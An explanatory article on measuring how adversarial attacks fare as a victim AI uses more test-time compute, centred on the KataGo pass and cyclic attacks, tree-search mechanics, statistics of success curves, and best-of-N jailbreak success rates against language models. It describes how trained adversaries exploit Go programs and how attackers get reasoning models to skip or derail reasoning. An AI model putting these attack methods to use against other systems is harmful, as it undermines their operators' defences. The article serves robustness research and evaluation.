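# Does an attack that fails against more search still matter? Measuring adversarial success against a victim's test-time compute

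## Attacks on AI systems that search or reason before acting

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail by choosing its inputs. The system under attack is the victim, and the person, program or trained agent attacking it is the adversary. Some victims can vary how much computation they use before acting. A Go program can examine more positions before it places a stone, and a language model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Computation used at this stage, rather than in training, is called test-time compute, and the amount a victim may use on one decision is its budget. Raising the budget often lowers an attack's success rate.

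When an attack wins less often against a victim that searches more, the win rates alone may not show why. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary won all 160 test games when KataGo played straight from its neural network, without search. It won 15.3% of games when KataGo made eight passes of look-ahead search per move, and none at 32 passes or more. A little look-ahead may have removed KataGo's weakness. Or the adversary may have been prepared for a different opponent, since it had trained only against KataGo without search and still predicted KataGo's replies in these games as if there were no search.

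In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. When a group loses its last liberty, the opponent captures it and removes it from the board. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring rules described by Wu (2019) in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, players score one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and the second player gets a fixed bonus for moving second.

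The adversary in the example exploits the way the game ends. Human players agree at the end on which stones cannot be saved and remove them before counting. The computer rules that KataGo trained on have no such step, and the board is scored almost as it stands. The adversary takes one corner and leaves stray stones across the large area that KataGo controls, which keep KataGo from scoring that territory. KataGo passes, the adversary passes, and KataGo loses on the count. Playing without search, KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games, while its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%.

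### What a threat model fixes

A success rate means little without a threat model, which states in advance the adversary's goal, its access to the victim and the actions open to it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025), distinguishes attacks that disrupt a service, attacks that force wrong outputs and attacks that extract private information. It also separates tampering with training from attacks on a system already in use. The passing attack forces a wrong output from a trained system, whose weights (the numbers a network learns in training) stay fixed throughout.

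A white-box adversary knows everything about the victim, including its architecture and training data. A black-box adversary knows little or nothing about the victim's internals and can at most submit queries and read the replies. A gray-box adversary falls in between and might, for instance, know the architecture but not the weights. NIST defends white-box tests, though they are often unrealistic, because they test a system against its worst case.

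These labels are imprecise. Wang and colleagues describe their access as gray-box, meaning that the adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and read its outputs but could not read its weights. NIST classifies attacks that use only a model's confidence scores as black-box, so nearly the same access could be called either. It is safer to state what the adversary could run and read. If the victim searches, the statement should also say whether the adversary knew the search budget and could run the victim at that budget, because access to the network alone is much less than access to the network plus its search.

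The actions an attacker is allowed to take matter just as much. In the KataGo experiments, the adversary could place stones or pass, like any player. Wang and colleagues contrast this with work by Lan and colleagues in 2022, who added two adversarially chosen moves to a board, which made KataGo play badly at budgets under 50 visits. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can dictate the opponent's moves could more easily make the opponent resign. They also report how much computing the adversary used alongside its win rate. Otherwise, anyone could "attack" KataGo by training a stronger Go program for longer, which would reveal no particular flaw. Their adversary is not a stronger Go program, because it loses to human amateurs.

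### How Monte Carlo tree search picks a move

KataGo looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used to beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo has a policy network that selects the next move and a value network that predicts the winner. KataGo's search relies on a single trained network with an output for each purpose. For any position, the policy output gives each legal move a probability, called its prior, and the value output estimates who will win.

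The program then builds a tree, with the current position at the root and possible moves as branches. It does so one visit at a time. A visit starts at the root and walks down the tree, at each position taking the move $a$ with the highest score:

$$V(a) + C\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

$V(a)$ is the average value of the positions already examined beneath the move, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. $P(a)$ is the prior from the policy output, $N(a)$ is the number of earlier visits through the move, and the sum is the total number of visits through all the moves available at that position. Wu set the constant $C$ to 1.1. The left-hand term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the right-hand term favours moves with a high prior and few visits.

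Eventually the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds the position, gets a value for it from the network, and updates the averages and counts along the path. If the game is over at that position, the program uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate. It then starts the next visit, and continues until the budget runs out. The more visits a move at the root has received, the more likely the program is to play it. Without search, the program takes a move directly from the policy output.

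### Why more visits help, and why they can miss

If the network overrates a move, visits beneath that move reach later positions, where the flaw is often clearer. Each low evaluation reduces the move's average value until the search prefers another move. The passing attack is an extreme case. Two passes end the game, so a search that tries a pass followed by the adversary's pass finds the true score and doesn't need the network's estimate. This is probably why so few visits weaken that attack so much.

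The expectation that search corrects errors has theoretical support. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT, the most widely used variant of Monte-Carlo tree search, converges to the best move as the amount of search grows without limit, as Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) recount in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. The proof concerns a scoring rule without a policy network, so it does not directly apply to KataGo. But KataGo's rule also ensures that search eventually tries every move with a non-zero prior, because the right-hand term grows without bound for any such move that gets no visits.

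Coquelin and Munos showed in 2007 that, in the worst case, the time UCT needs to find the best move grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. KataGo's formula gives a more concrete example of the delay. At some position inside the tree, the adversary has two replies, an ordinary one with a prior of 0.99 and a refutation with a prior of 0.01. KataGo scores an unvisited move somewhat below the average of the position it comes from. If the ordinary reply keeps returning the same value, the refutation gets its first visit after about 500 visits to that position. If the refutation's prior is 1 in 10,000, it takes about 3.3 million visits.

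If the value output also misjudges the position after the refutation, the search goes back to the ordinary reply after the first visit. Wu noticed the same problem in training, where a good move with a bad first evaluation could get no further search and stay undiscovered. To address this, Wu forced a minimum number of visits to root moves that the search had already tried once.

Lee Sedol's one win against AlphaGo, in the fourth game of their match, looks like a case of this. According to a forum post, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, AlphaGo team leader Demis Hassabis said in an interview that the program had given the decisive move a chance of less than 1 in 10,000. The poster inferred that the search had hardly examined the move before Lee played it. This account is second-hand, but the aftermath is better documented. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win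 Against Computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying that the value network's estimate was around 70% when AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79 and dropped only at move 87. After the game, beSUCCESS reported, AlphaGo's lead researcher David Silver said that a strong player might be able to push the program into a hole in its knowledge. An adversary that trains against a fixed victim systematically pushes it into such holes.

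After the search finds a refutation, its earlier visits still count toward the move's estimated value. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) describes how UCT can sample a bad move so many times that later evidence shifts the estimate only slowly. For example, if 1,000 visits have given a move an average winning chance of 0.8 and every later visit returns 0, the average takes another 600 visits to fall to 0.5. A program with a small search budget may have to move before then.

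Search has the most trouble correcting errors that recur throughout the tree. For example, KataGo's network misjudges groups that join up into a large ring. David Wu, KataGo's author, suggested an explanation in the comments on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*. The network passes information only between neighbouring points, layer by layer, so it plausibly learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals along the stones. This works for branching groups, but in a ring the totals can travel round and count the same liberties two or three times, which makes a group in danger look safe. Wu put more than 70% confidence in this account, and estimated that such rings, where the group is not already safe for other reasons, occur in under 0.1% of ordinary games, too few for training to correct the error. Every position in which the ring is still intact is misjudged in the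 same way, so extra visits to those positions don't correct the evaluation. The correction has to come from positions close to the capture, which the tree may not reach.

More search can even make decisions worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan constructed artificial games in which every position is a win or a loss, and in the harshest version any wrong move from a winning position gives up the win. They proved that UCT can make worse choices in that version as its budget grows, even with a perfect evaluation of each position, because good and bad moves lead to subtrees with nearly the same proportion of winning positions deep down, so their averages converge. The theorem requires an extremely strong preference for exploration. For a budget of 1,000 positions, the constant that weights exploration must be about 8,500, in a game whose values are only +1 and −1. Their experiments found the effect in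 a range of these games. This is weak evidence about Go, but it shows that an added visit doesn't always help.

### Reasoning length as a budget

A language model produces its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reasoning model writes a chain of intermediate steps before answering, and can revise earlier steps along the way. The natural measure of its test-time compute is the number of reasoning tokens. An operator can also use more compute by sampling several answers to the same question and taking the most common one, in which case the measure is the number of samples. As in Go, the hope with both methods is that more computation will correct a mistake in the first response.

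An operator has less control over how much compute a reasoning model uses than over how much a tree search uses. A Go program runs the number of visits its operator sets, whatever the adversary plays, whereas a reasoning model partly determines when its own reasoning stops. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI's study of its o1-preview and o1-mini models, acknowledges that the experimenters had imperfect control over the amount of reasoning. An attacker could sometimes get a model to skip its reasoning or to reason unproductively. The amount of reasoning an experimenter requests may therefore differ from the amount the model uses, and an adversary can exploit this.

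Language models also lack a counterpart to the convergence theorem. In Go, a long enough line of play reaches a finished game, and the rules determine who won. A chain of reasoning usually has no such outside check, since the model that made the mistake also writes and judges the later steps. A majority vote over many samples converges on the model's most frequent answer, which may be wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the samples are independent. A model that is right 60% of the time on a single try will be right about 85% of the time by majority vote over 25 samples. If it is right only 40% of the time on a single try, the vote will be right about 15% of the time. An attack that lowers the model's single-try accuracy from 60% to 40% therefore lowers accuracy by about 70 percentage points for a victim that takes 25 samples, compared with 20 points for one that takes a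 single sample.

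## What the success curve is and how to measure it

More computation defeated the passing attack but made the attack on the majority-voting model more damaging. A success curve can show either result because it plots an attack's success rate against the victim's compute budget. To interpret the curve, a reader needs to know what else changed with the budget and how many attempts each point is based on.

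### One attack and the best attack

Let $s_a(b)$ be the probability that attack $a$ reaches its goal against a victim with budget $b$. Keeping the attack the same while $b$ varies gives a fixed-attack curve. The success rate in an experiment only estimates $s_a(b)$. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that comparing two success rates is meaningful only if both estimate comparable quantities. They liken a mismatch to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Every point on a success curve should therefore use the same goal, the same mix of targets and the same test of success.

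A defender has to worry about other attacks too. Let $S_c(b)$ be the highest success probability that any attack costing at most $c$ can reach at budget $b$:

$$S_c(b)=\max_{a:\,\mathrm{cost}(a)\le c}\ s_a(b)$$

This is the best-attack curve. Any attack within the limit $c$ is included in the formula's maximum, so $s_a(b)\le S_c(b)$ at every budget, and the fixed-attack curve is a lower bound on the best-attack curve. If the fixed-attack curve is high at some budget, an attack within the limit works there. If it is low, the best-attack curve may lie anywhere between that value and 100%. For example, the passing attack won no games at 32 visits, but a second attack by Wang and colleagues beat the same network in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. The best attack may also differ from one budget to the next, so $S_c(b)$ can stay high even if each attack's curve eventually drops to zero.

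The limit $c$ on the attacker's compute determines which attacks count towards $S_c(b)$. The second attack took about 2,223 V100 GPU-days to train, compared with 20 for the passing attack, so it counts only if $c$ is at least that large. With no limit, the curve for Go would never fall below 50%. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) points out that a program wins half its games against itself, so an attacker could reach 50% by matching the victim's training and search.

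Tseng and colleagues also ask how little training compute an adversary needs to reach a given success rate. Experiments can give only an upper bound on this minimum, because nobody can try every possible way of training an adversary. For the victim's own compute, they define robustness as the rate at which its win rate rises as it searches more, taking the slowest rise over all adversaries. This slope should be reported with the attack's success rate, because an attack that wins 1% of games at every budget has a slope of zero but is less of a threat than one that falls from 95% to 60%.

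### Choosing the budgets

Visits are a convenient unit for KataGo, but they don't measure computation exactly. KataGo stores its network's evaluations and reuses them when a position recurs. David Wu told Wang and colleagues that this typically saves 20% to 50% of the computation in a search. A visit also takes more computation on a larger network. One pass through the largest network that Wang and colleagues measured took about 48 times as many arithmetic operations as one pass through the smallest. A curve for a single network can use visits, but a comparison between networks needs a common unit such as arithmetic operations. Reasoning tokens have the same limitation, since a larger language model needs more computation per token.

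Experimenters usually increase the budget by a constant ratio, such as doubling it, and plot it on a logarithmic axis. This suits Go, where Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's Elo rating rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its visits. For one network, they extrapolated a gain of about 834 points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, or roughly 148 points per doubling. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to winning odds of 10 to 1, so at that rate the program beats a copy of itself with half as many visits about 70% of the time. If the budgets were evenly spaced instead, ten of them from 1 visit to 10 million would include only one below a million, and the passing attack's whole decline, between 1 and 32 visits, would fall between the first two points.

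The range of budgets tested should include those that operators use. The residual success rate is the success rate at the budget in use, so it can only be extrapolated from a curve that stops short of that budget. A curve may also extend far beyond practical budgets. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo at 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo, another strong Go program, used 80,000 when it beat top professionals.

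Plotting attack success against the number of tokens a reasoning model actually used can mislead. A model may reason longer about questions it finds hard, and an attack may work better on those same questions. Success would then rise with tokens used, even if extra reasoning made the attack less likely to succeed on every question. Comparing requested budgets on the same questions avoids this problem, much as a clinical trial compares patients by the treatment they were assigned. Reports should still give the number of tokens used, since a model may not use the budget requested and an attack may work by cutting the reasoning short.

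The victim's total compute over several attempts is even harder to interpret. For one of its attacks, OpenAI added up this compute over up to 25 attempts, stopping at the first success. An early success makes the total small, which by itself can make the attack look more effective at low compute.

### Keeping other things equal

Ideally, only the victim's budget changes from one point on the curve to the next. Both Go studies keep the adversary at 600 visits per move in their main tests. This limit probably doesn't weaken the attack much, because Wang and colleagues found no benefit from more adversary visits when the victim used 4,096.

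Wang and colleagues had more trouble keeping the victim the same. Their second attack won 82% of games against KataGo at 1 million visits per move and 72% at 10 million. To finish the games in reasonable time, they ran 10 parallel search threads at 1 million visits and 1,024 at 10 million. More threads tend to weaken KataGo at a given number of visits, because each thread selects a position to search before the others have returned their results. The drop in win rate may therefore understate the effect of the extra visits. At 4,096 visits, they tested KataGo with and without a rule that stops it from passing too early. The attack won 95.7% of games with the rule and 97.3% without it. Only the 97.3% figure belongs on a curve with the results at 1 million and 10 million visits, because those also come from KataGo without the rule.

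With language models, a judge, often another model, has to decide whether a response counts as a success. If the judge accepts a fraction $t$ of true successes and a fraction $f$ of failures, a true success rate $s$ produces a measured rate of $ts+f(1-s)$. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each. The mix could also differ between two budgets of one model, for instance if longer reasoning changes the style of its answers. And if the judge accepts 2% of failures, the curve will level off at 2% even if the attack has stopped working entirely.

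Extra computation also makes a victim better at its ordinary task, so each compute budget needs a baseline without the attack. For example, a model might misclassify 30% of attacked images and 15% of clean ones when it has little time to reason, but only 20% of attacked images and 5% of clean ones when it has more. Its error rate on attacked images has fallen by a third, but the attack still adds 15 percentage points to the error rate. When OpenAI measured accuracy on clean and attacked versions of the same images, both generally improved with compute.

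Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) deal with this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by counting only examples the model got right before the attack. If an experimenter applied that rule separately at each budget, the set of examples would change along the curve. A victim with more compute would also get harder examples right, and those may be easier to attack. It is safer to keep only the examples the victim gets right at every budget.

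In Go, the baseline can be an ordinary opponent. Tseng and colleagues use a copy of the victim fixed at 512 visits. At 148 Elo points per doubling, this copy would win 50% of games against the victim at 512 visits and about 7% at 4,096. An adversary whose win rate falls at this pace may be losing only because the victim has become stronger in general. The strongest adversaries in their tests stayed above the baseline, so the victim needed more search to beat them than to beat the 512-visit copy.

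### What 50 games can show

The 82% and 72% win rates come from 41 and 36 wins, each in 50 games. Both Go studies plot their win rates with Clopper-Pearson intervals, which give the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a count. For $k$ wins in $n$ games, the lower end of a 95% interval is the true rate at which $k$ or more wins would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would. The method uses exact binomial probabilities, so it works for small samples and counts of zero.

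For 41 wins in 50 the interval runs from 69% to 91%, and for 36 wins it runs from 58% to 84%. The wide overlap between these intervals doesn't settle whether the rates differ, but Fisher's exact test addresses that question directly. If the true rate were the same at both budgets, 77 wins in 100 games would split at least as unevenly as 41 and 36 about 34% of the time. The samples alone therefore don't establish a decline. They don't establish that the rate stayed level either, since an approximate 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 26 percentage points to a rise of 6. An 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 82% to 72% would require about 280 games at each budget.

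The evidence for a decline at lower budgets is much stronger. If the adversary's true win rate at 1 million visits were still the 97.3% measured at 4,096, it would lose nine or more games in fewer than one in 100,000 series of 50 games. Its success almost certainly fell between those two budgets, and it may or may not have kept falling at higher ones.

An attack that fails 50 times in a row may still have a success rate of about 7%. That is the upper end of the interval, the rate $p$ at which $(1-p)^{50}=0.025$. Bringing the upper end below 1% takes about 370 attempts without a success, and bringing it below 0.1% takes about 3,700. Similarly, as Wang and colleagues note, ELF OpenGo's 20 wins in 20 games against top professionals establish only that its true win rate is above about 83%.

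These calculations assume independent attempts. If 1,000 attempts on a language model consist of 100 tries at each of 10 requests, we may learn a lot about those requests but little about requests in general. Treating the attempts as 1,000 independent results would make the interval much too narrow.

### Curves that look flat

A success rate near 100% can barely change even as the attack becomes much harder. Suppose an adversary's odds of beating a victim that uses one visit are 10,000 to 1, and each doubling of visits makes the victim 148 Elo points stronger against that adversary. Each doubling then divides the odds by about 2.3, which lowers the log-odds, $\log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}$, by 0.37, where $s$ is the success rate.

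| Victim visits | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99.99% | 4.00 |
| 16 | 99.7% | 2.52 |
| 256 | 91.6% | 1.04 |
| 4,096 | 26.6% | −0.44 |
| 65,536 | 1.2% | −1.92 |

The log-odds of success fall by 1.48 at every step, because the difficulty rises steadily. On an ordinary axis the same curve looks flat and then collapses, as if the victim had crossed a threshold above 256 visits. A log-odds scale also spreads out low success rates. A fall from 2% to 0.2% looks negligible on an ordinary axis, but it means that an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. Howe and colleagues plot some of their attack success rates on a log-odds scale.

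Log-odds can't make up for missing data. Wang and colleagues' second attack won all 1,048 games in one test against KataGo without search. The log-odds of a perfect record are infinite, and the Clopper-Pearson interval gives only a lower limit of about 2.5, so the true value could be 3 or 6. Playing more games would narrow this down, but weakening the attack until it sometimes fails often takes less work. Howe and colleagues chose different attack strengths for different tasks to avoid success rates stuck at 0% or 100%. A graded outcome, such as winning margin, can help too. The passing adversary's average winning margin kept growing during training after its win rate had come close to 100%.

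### One attempt or many

An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A 2% success rate becomes about 87% over 100 attempts. A 0.2% rate becomes 18% over 100 attempts and 86% over 1,000.

Published comparisons sometimes mix the two measures. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a language model to comply with requests it should refuse. The study concluded that the first jailbreak was more effective, but the first had 392 chances at each request, while the second had one. With 392 independent chances, even a jailbreak with a 1% success rate per response would succeed on about 98% of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of 160 unaltered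 requests to the model Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a setting that makes its output highly random. Even without a jailbreak, at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. A success curve should therefore use the same number of attempts at every budget.

The formula gives too high an answer if some targets are much weaker than others. If 2% of requests always get through and the rest never do, the success rate is 2% after one attempt and still 2% after 100. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the cases in between. They assume that the success rate per attempt varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a mean of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts, averaged over requests,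 is then

$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. With $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=19.6$, the average rate is again 2%, but 100 attempts succeed on only about 52% of requests, compared with 87% if all requests were equally vulnerable. When $N$ is large, the share of requests that still hold out shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. In this example, halving it takes nearly six times as many attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the same pattern: the chance of failure falls exponentially on each individual problem, but problems with tiny success rates slow the average decline.

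A curve for single attempts therefore doesn't determine the curve for many. When Chouldechova and colleagues made a model's output more random, the average success rate per attempt stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose. The success rate for more requests had risen from practically zero to slightly above zero. A larger reasoning budget might spread an attack's successes over more requests or concentrate them on fewer. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on a single attempt but better over 15. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar reversal and recommends publishing records of individual attempts, so that readers can calculate success rates for both single and repeated attempts.

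Attempts on the same target can also affect one another. If a victim always responds to the same input in the same way, 100 identical attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. An attacker can do better than the formula predicts by learning from each failure, but will do worse if the operator blocks their account after a few failures. The judge's mistakes also accumulate. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success, even if the attack never works.

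## Two attacks on the Go program KataGo at rising search budgets

The same training method produced two attacks on KataGo. One tricks KataGo into passing, and it won no games once KataGo used 32 visits per move. The other won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and still won most of its games at 10 million.

### Training against a frozen opponent

KataGo learned Go by self-play, in which a program plays both sides of every game and trains on the results. Wang and colleagues instead trained a new network by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, which they call victim-play. Because KataGo's weights never change, the new network can find a single weakness and exploit it repeatedly. It trains only on positions where it is to move, so that it learns to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

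The adversary's network starts from random weights. The threat model doesn't allow copying KataGo's weights, and a random start also makes the adversary more likely to find weaknesses than to become a slightly better KataGo. Its network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in its victim's. Since a random player almost always loses to KataGo and learns little from losing, training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones.

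The adversary also searches before each move. In self-play, the search can use one network for both sides, but here that would mean predicting KataGo's replies from the adversary's own policy output. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote a variant of tree search called A-MCTS-S. On the adversary's turns, it follows the move with the highest score, much as KataGo's search does. On the victim's turns, it runs KataGo's network on the position and draws a reply at random, using the probabilities in the policy output. Positions where the victim is to move don't count towards the averages or visit totals unless the game has ended, presumably because the adversary's network was never trained on them.

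This opponent model is exact when KataGo plays without search. When KataGo does search, the model is wrong wherever search changes KataGo's move. Suppose the policy output gives a losing pass 90% probability and a good defensive move 10%. About nine in ten of the adversary's visits through that position will lead to an immediate win, so the adversary will steer towards that position. If KataGo needs only a few visits to reject the pass, the adversary will have prepared for a mistake that KataGo doesn't make.

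### The pass attack

The pass attack took 34 million training steps, about 0.3% as many as its victim. The best version won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its final move that it would win by 135 points on average, when it was one move from losing by 86. The attack also became specific to the network it trained against. By the end of training, it won only about 22% of games against an older KataGo network that it had beaten more than 90% of the time earlier in training.

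With 200 visits per move, the adversary won 100% of games against KataGo without search, but only 15.3% against KataGo at 8 visits. Giving the adversary more visits did not raise its win rate against KataGo at 8 visits. *Pass attack*, a page by FAR AI, the research group to which several of the study's authors belonged, puts the attack's limit at around 8 victim visits, even when the adversary predicts the victim's search exactly.

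Much cruder attacks can exploit KataGo when it plays without search. A script that played random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of games in which KataGo played black. None of the scripts that Wang and colleagues tried worked well once KataGo used 4 visits.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, object that the pass attack loses under the scoring that human players use. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo lost under the rules they had configured it to use, with its options for human-style passing turned off. KataGo had some training under these rules, though perhaps not much. Its author told Wang and colleagues that games under a slightly modified version of the rules made up a few percent of the training data, or as much as 20%, depending on which differences between rule sets matter.

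To test whether passing was the cause, Wang and colleagues added a rule to KataGo's code that forbids it from passing while it has a legal move outside completely secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. The rule had little effect on KataGo's general strength. The protected version won about 46% of 1,000 games against the ordinary one, both without search and at 2,048 visits. The rule also lengthened the average game against the adversary from 95 moves to 421.

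### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against KataGo with the passing rule switched on. Training took 545 million steps, 16 times as many as the pass attack, and the later stages used victims that searched. This adversary exploited a different weakness, KataGo's misjudgement of groups that form a ring.

The adversary first places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then encircles the ring from outside and fills its liberties, while KataGo plays elsewhere instead of saving it. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances was above 90% before move 10, and the adversary began to set its trap at move 20. The attack needs space and won only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

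Most games end in a rout. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* shows eight sample games against KataGo at 10 million visits. The adversary won six, each by at least 89 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5 points. It loses heavily when it fails to capture the ring because it has given up almost everything else on the board. Unlike the pass attack, the cyclic attack doesn't depend on the scoring rules, because it captures the ring.

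The published results for KataGo without the passing rule are:

| Victim visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Log-odds | Victim search threads |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | – | – |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 1.56 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% | 0.66 | 10 |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% | 0.41 | 1,024 |

The table leaves out the 95.7% win rate against KataGo with the passing rule on, although that was the victim the adversary trained against.

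Searching beyond 600 visits per move didn't help the adversary, probably because A-MCTS-S always predicts KataGo's replies from its policy output alone, without search. More visits therefore help the adversary choose better moves against a KataGo that doesn't search, but the KataGo it plays does search.

A human can also carry out the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the plan from the adversary's games and beat KataGo when it was using 100,000 visits. The human had surrounded the ring by move 122, but KataGo resigned only at move 210, when it could no longer save the stones.

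The same expert beat Leela Zero, another strong Go program, at 100,000 visits, which shows that Leela Zero has the weakness too. The trained adversary did far worse against Leela Zero, winning 8 of 132 games (6%) when the program used up to 40,000 visits. But the adversary had never trained against Leela Zero and was still predicting its replies from KataGo's network, so the low win rate is weak evidence that Leela Zero lacks the weakness.

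### Two rates of decline

Both attacks win less often as KataGo searches more, but the pass attack weakens much faster. It won all 160 games against KataGo without search, which implies winning odds of at least 43 to 1, using the lower end of the 95% interval. At 8 visits its odds were about 1 to 5.5, so an eightfold increase in visits cut them by a factor of roughly 200 or more. The cyclic attack's odds were 36 to 1 at 4,096 visits and 2.6 to 1 at 10 million, so they fell by a factor of 14 while visits rose by a factor of about 2,400.

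Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo reaches superhuman strength at around 128 visits. The pass attack stops working at a much smaller search budget, while the cyclic attack still works at much larger ones.

The cyclic attack's win rate also falls more slowly with added search than an ordinary opponent's would. Wang and colleagues' estimate implies that KataGo gains 148 Elo points each time its visits double, so every tenfold increase would divide an ordinary opponent's odds of winning by about 17. An opponent that won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits would win about 4% at 1 million and 0.25% at 10 million, whereas the cyclic adversary won 82% and 72%. The comparison is rough, since the estimate comes from an older KataGo network and nobody has shown that the gains continue at the same rate up to 10 million visits, but these uncertainties can't easily explain such a large gap.

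Similar attacks also weaken when the victim searches more. Timbers and colleagues (2022), cited by Wang and colleagues, trained an adversary against a private copy of AlphaZero. The adversary won 90% of games without search and 65% at 800 visits. Later cyclic adversaries weaken at different rates, and Tseng and colleagues report that one still won 56% of games against a May 2024 KataGo network at 65,536 visits.

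### Extending the cyclic curve to 50%

At what budget would KataGo win half its games against the cyclic adversary? A straight line through the three log-odds values in the table gives a rough answer. With $s$ as the adversary's success rate and $b$ as the number of visits, an unweighted least-squares fit is

$$\log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}=2.79-0.345\,\log_{10} b$$

Each tenfold increase in visits divides the adversary's odds of winning by about 2.2, and the fitted line reaches a 50% win rate at about 120 million visits. The fit looks good, giving win rates of 97.2%, 84% and 70% at the three budgets and about 99.8% at a single visit, which is compatible with 1,000 straight wins.

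However, three points usually lie close to some line, and two of these come from only 50 games each. Sampling error alone could put the 50% point anywhere from roughly 20 million to 2 billion visits. The estimate also depends heavily on which points we use. A line through the first two reaches 50% at about 56 million visits, and a line through the last two reaches it at about 450 million.

The high thread count at 10 million visits may also have inflated the 72%. If the adversary's true rate against a victim with 10 threads were 60%, the fitted line would reach 50% at about 33 million visits.

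The curve also need not be straight. In the Elo system, a player's log-odds against an opponent depend only on the difference in their ratings. If KataGo's rating rises steadily with the logarithm of its visits, its log-odds against an opponent with a fixed rating must follow a straight line. But a single rating can't describe this adversary, which beats KataGo and loses to amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo. Its curve could drop sharply once the search is deep enough to reach the capture of most rings. It could also flatten out if the adversary can often set traps too deep for any practical search. The 120 million figure suggests that the attack would probably remain a threat somewhat beyond 10 million visits, but it shouldn't be taken as a budget at which KataGo becomes safe.

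### Altered positions

Lan and colleagues measured a different kind of success against KataGo with search. They took 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, had played against itself, and looked for positions where adding one or two meaningless stones would mislead KataGo. Stones counted as meaningless if they barely changed the winning chances according to a stronger check, KataGo with 800 simulations (roughly equivalent to visits). The policy attack succeeded if the altered position made KataGo choose a move that lowered its winning chance by at least 50 percentage points. The value attack succeeded if KataGo's estimate of the winning chance was wrong by at least that much.

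With two added stones, the policy attack succeeded in all 19 games at budgets of 1, 5, 10 and 25 simulations. At 50 simulations, the highest budget tested, it succeeded in 13 of 19 games, or 68%. With so few games, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 43% to 87%. The value attack's success rate fell from 100% without search to 58% at 50 simulations.

These percentages measure how often the program found at least one altered position where KataGo made a mistake, out of about 600,000 per game on average, so they aren't win rates. Lan and colleagues also repeated the search for such positions at every budget, so their curve comes closer to a best-attack curve than the two from Wang and colleagues do. For the policy attack, the average number of positions tried per game rose from about 12,000 when KataGo used 25 simulations to about 90,000 when it used 50. KataGo's mistakes also became less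 obvious. Amateur players could confirm all the sampled errors that the network made without search, but only 70% of those it made with search.

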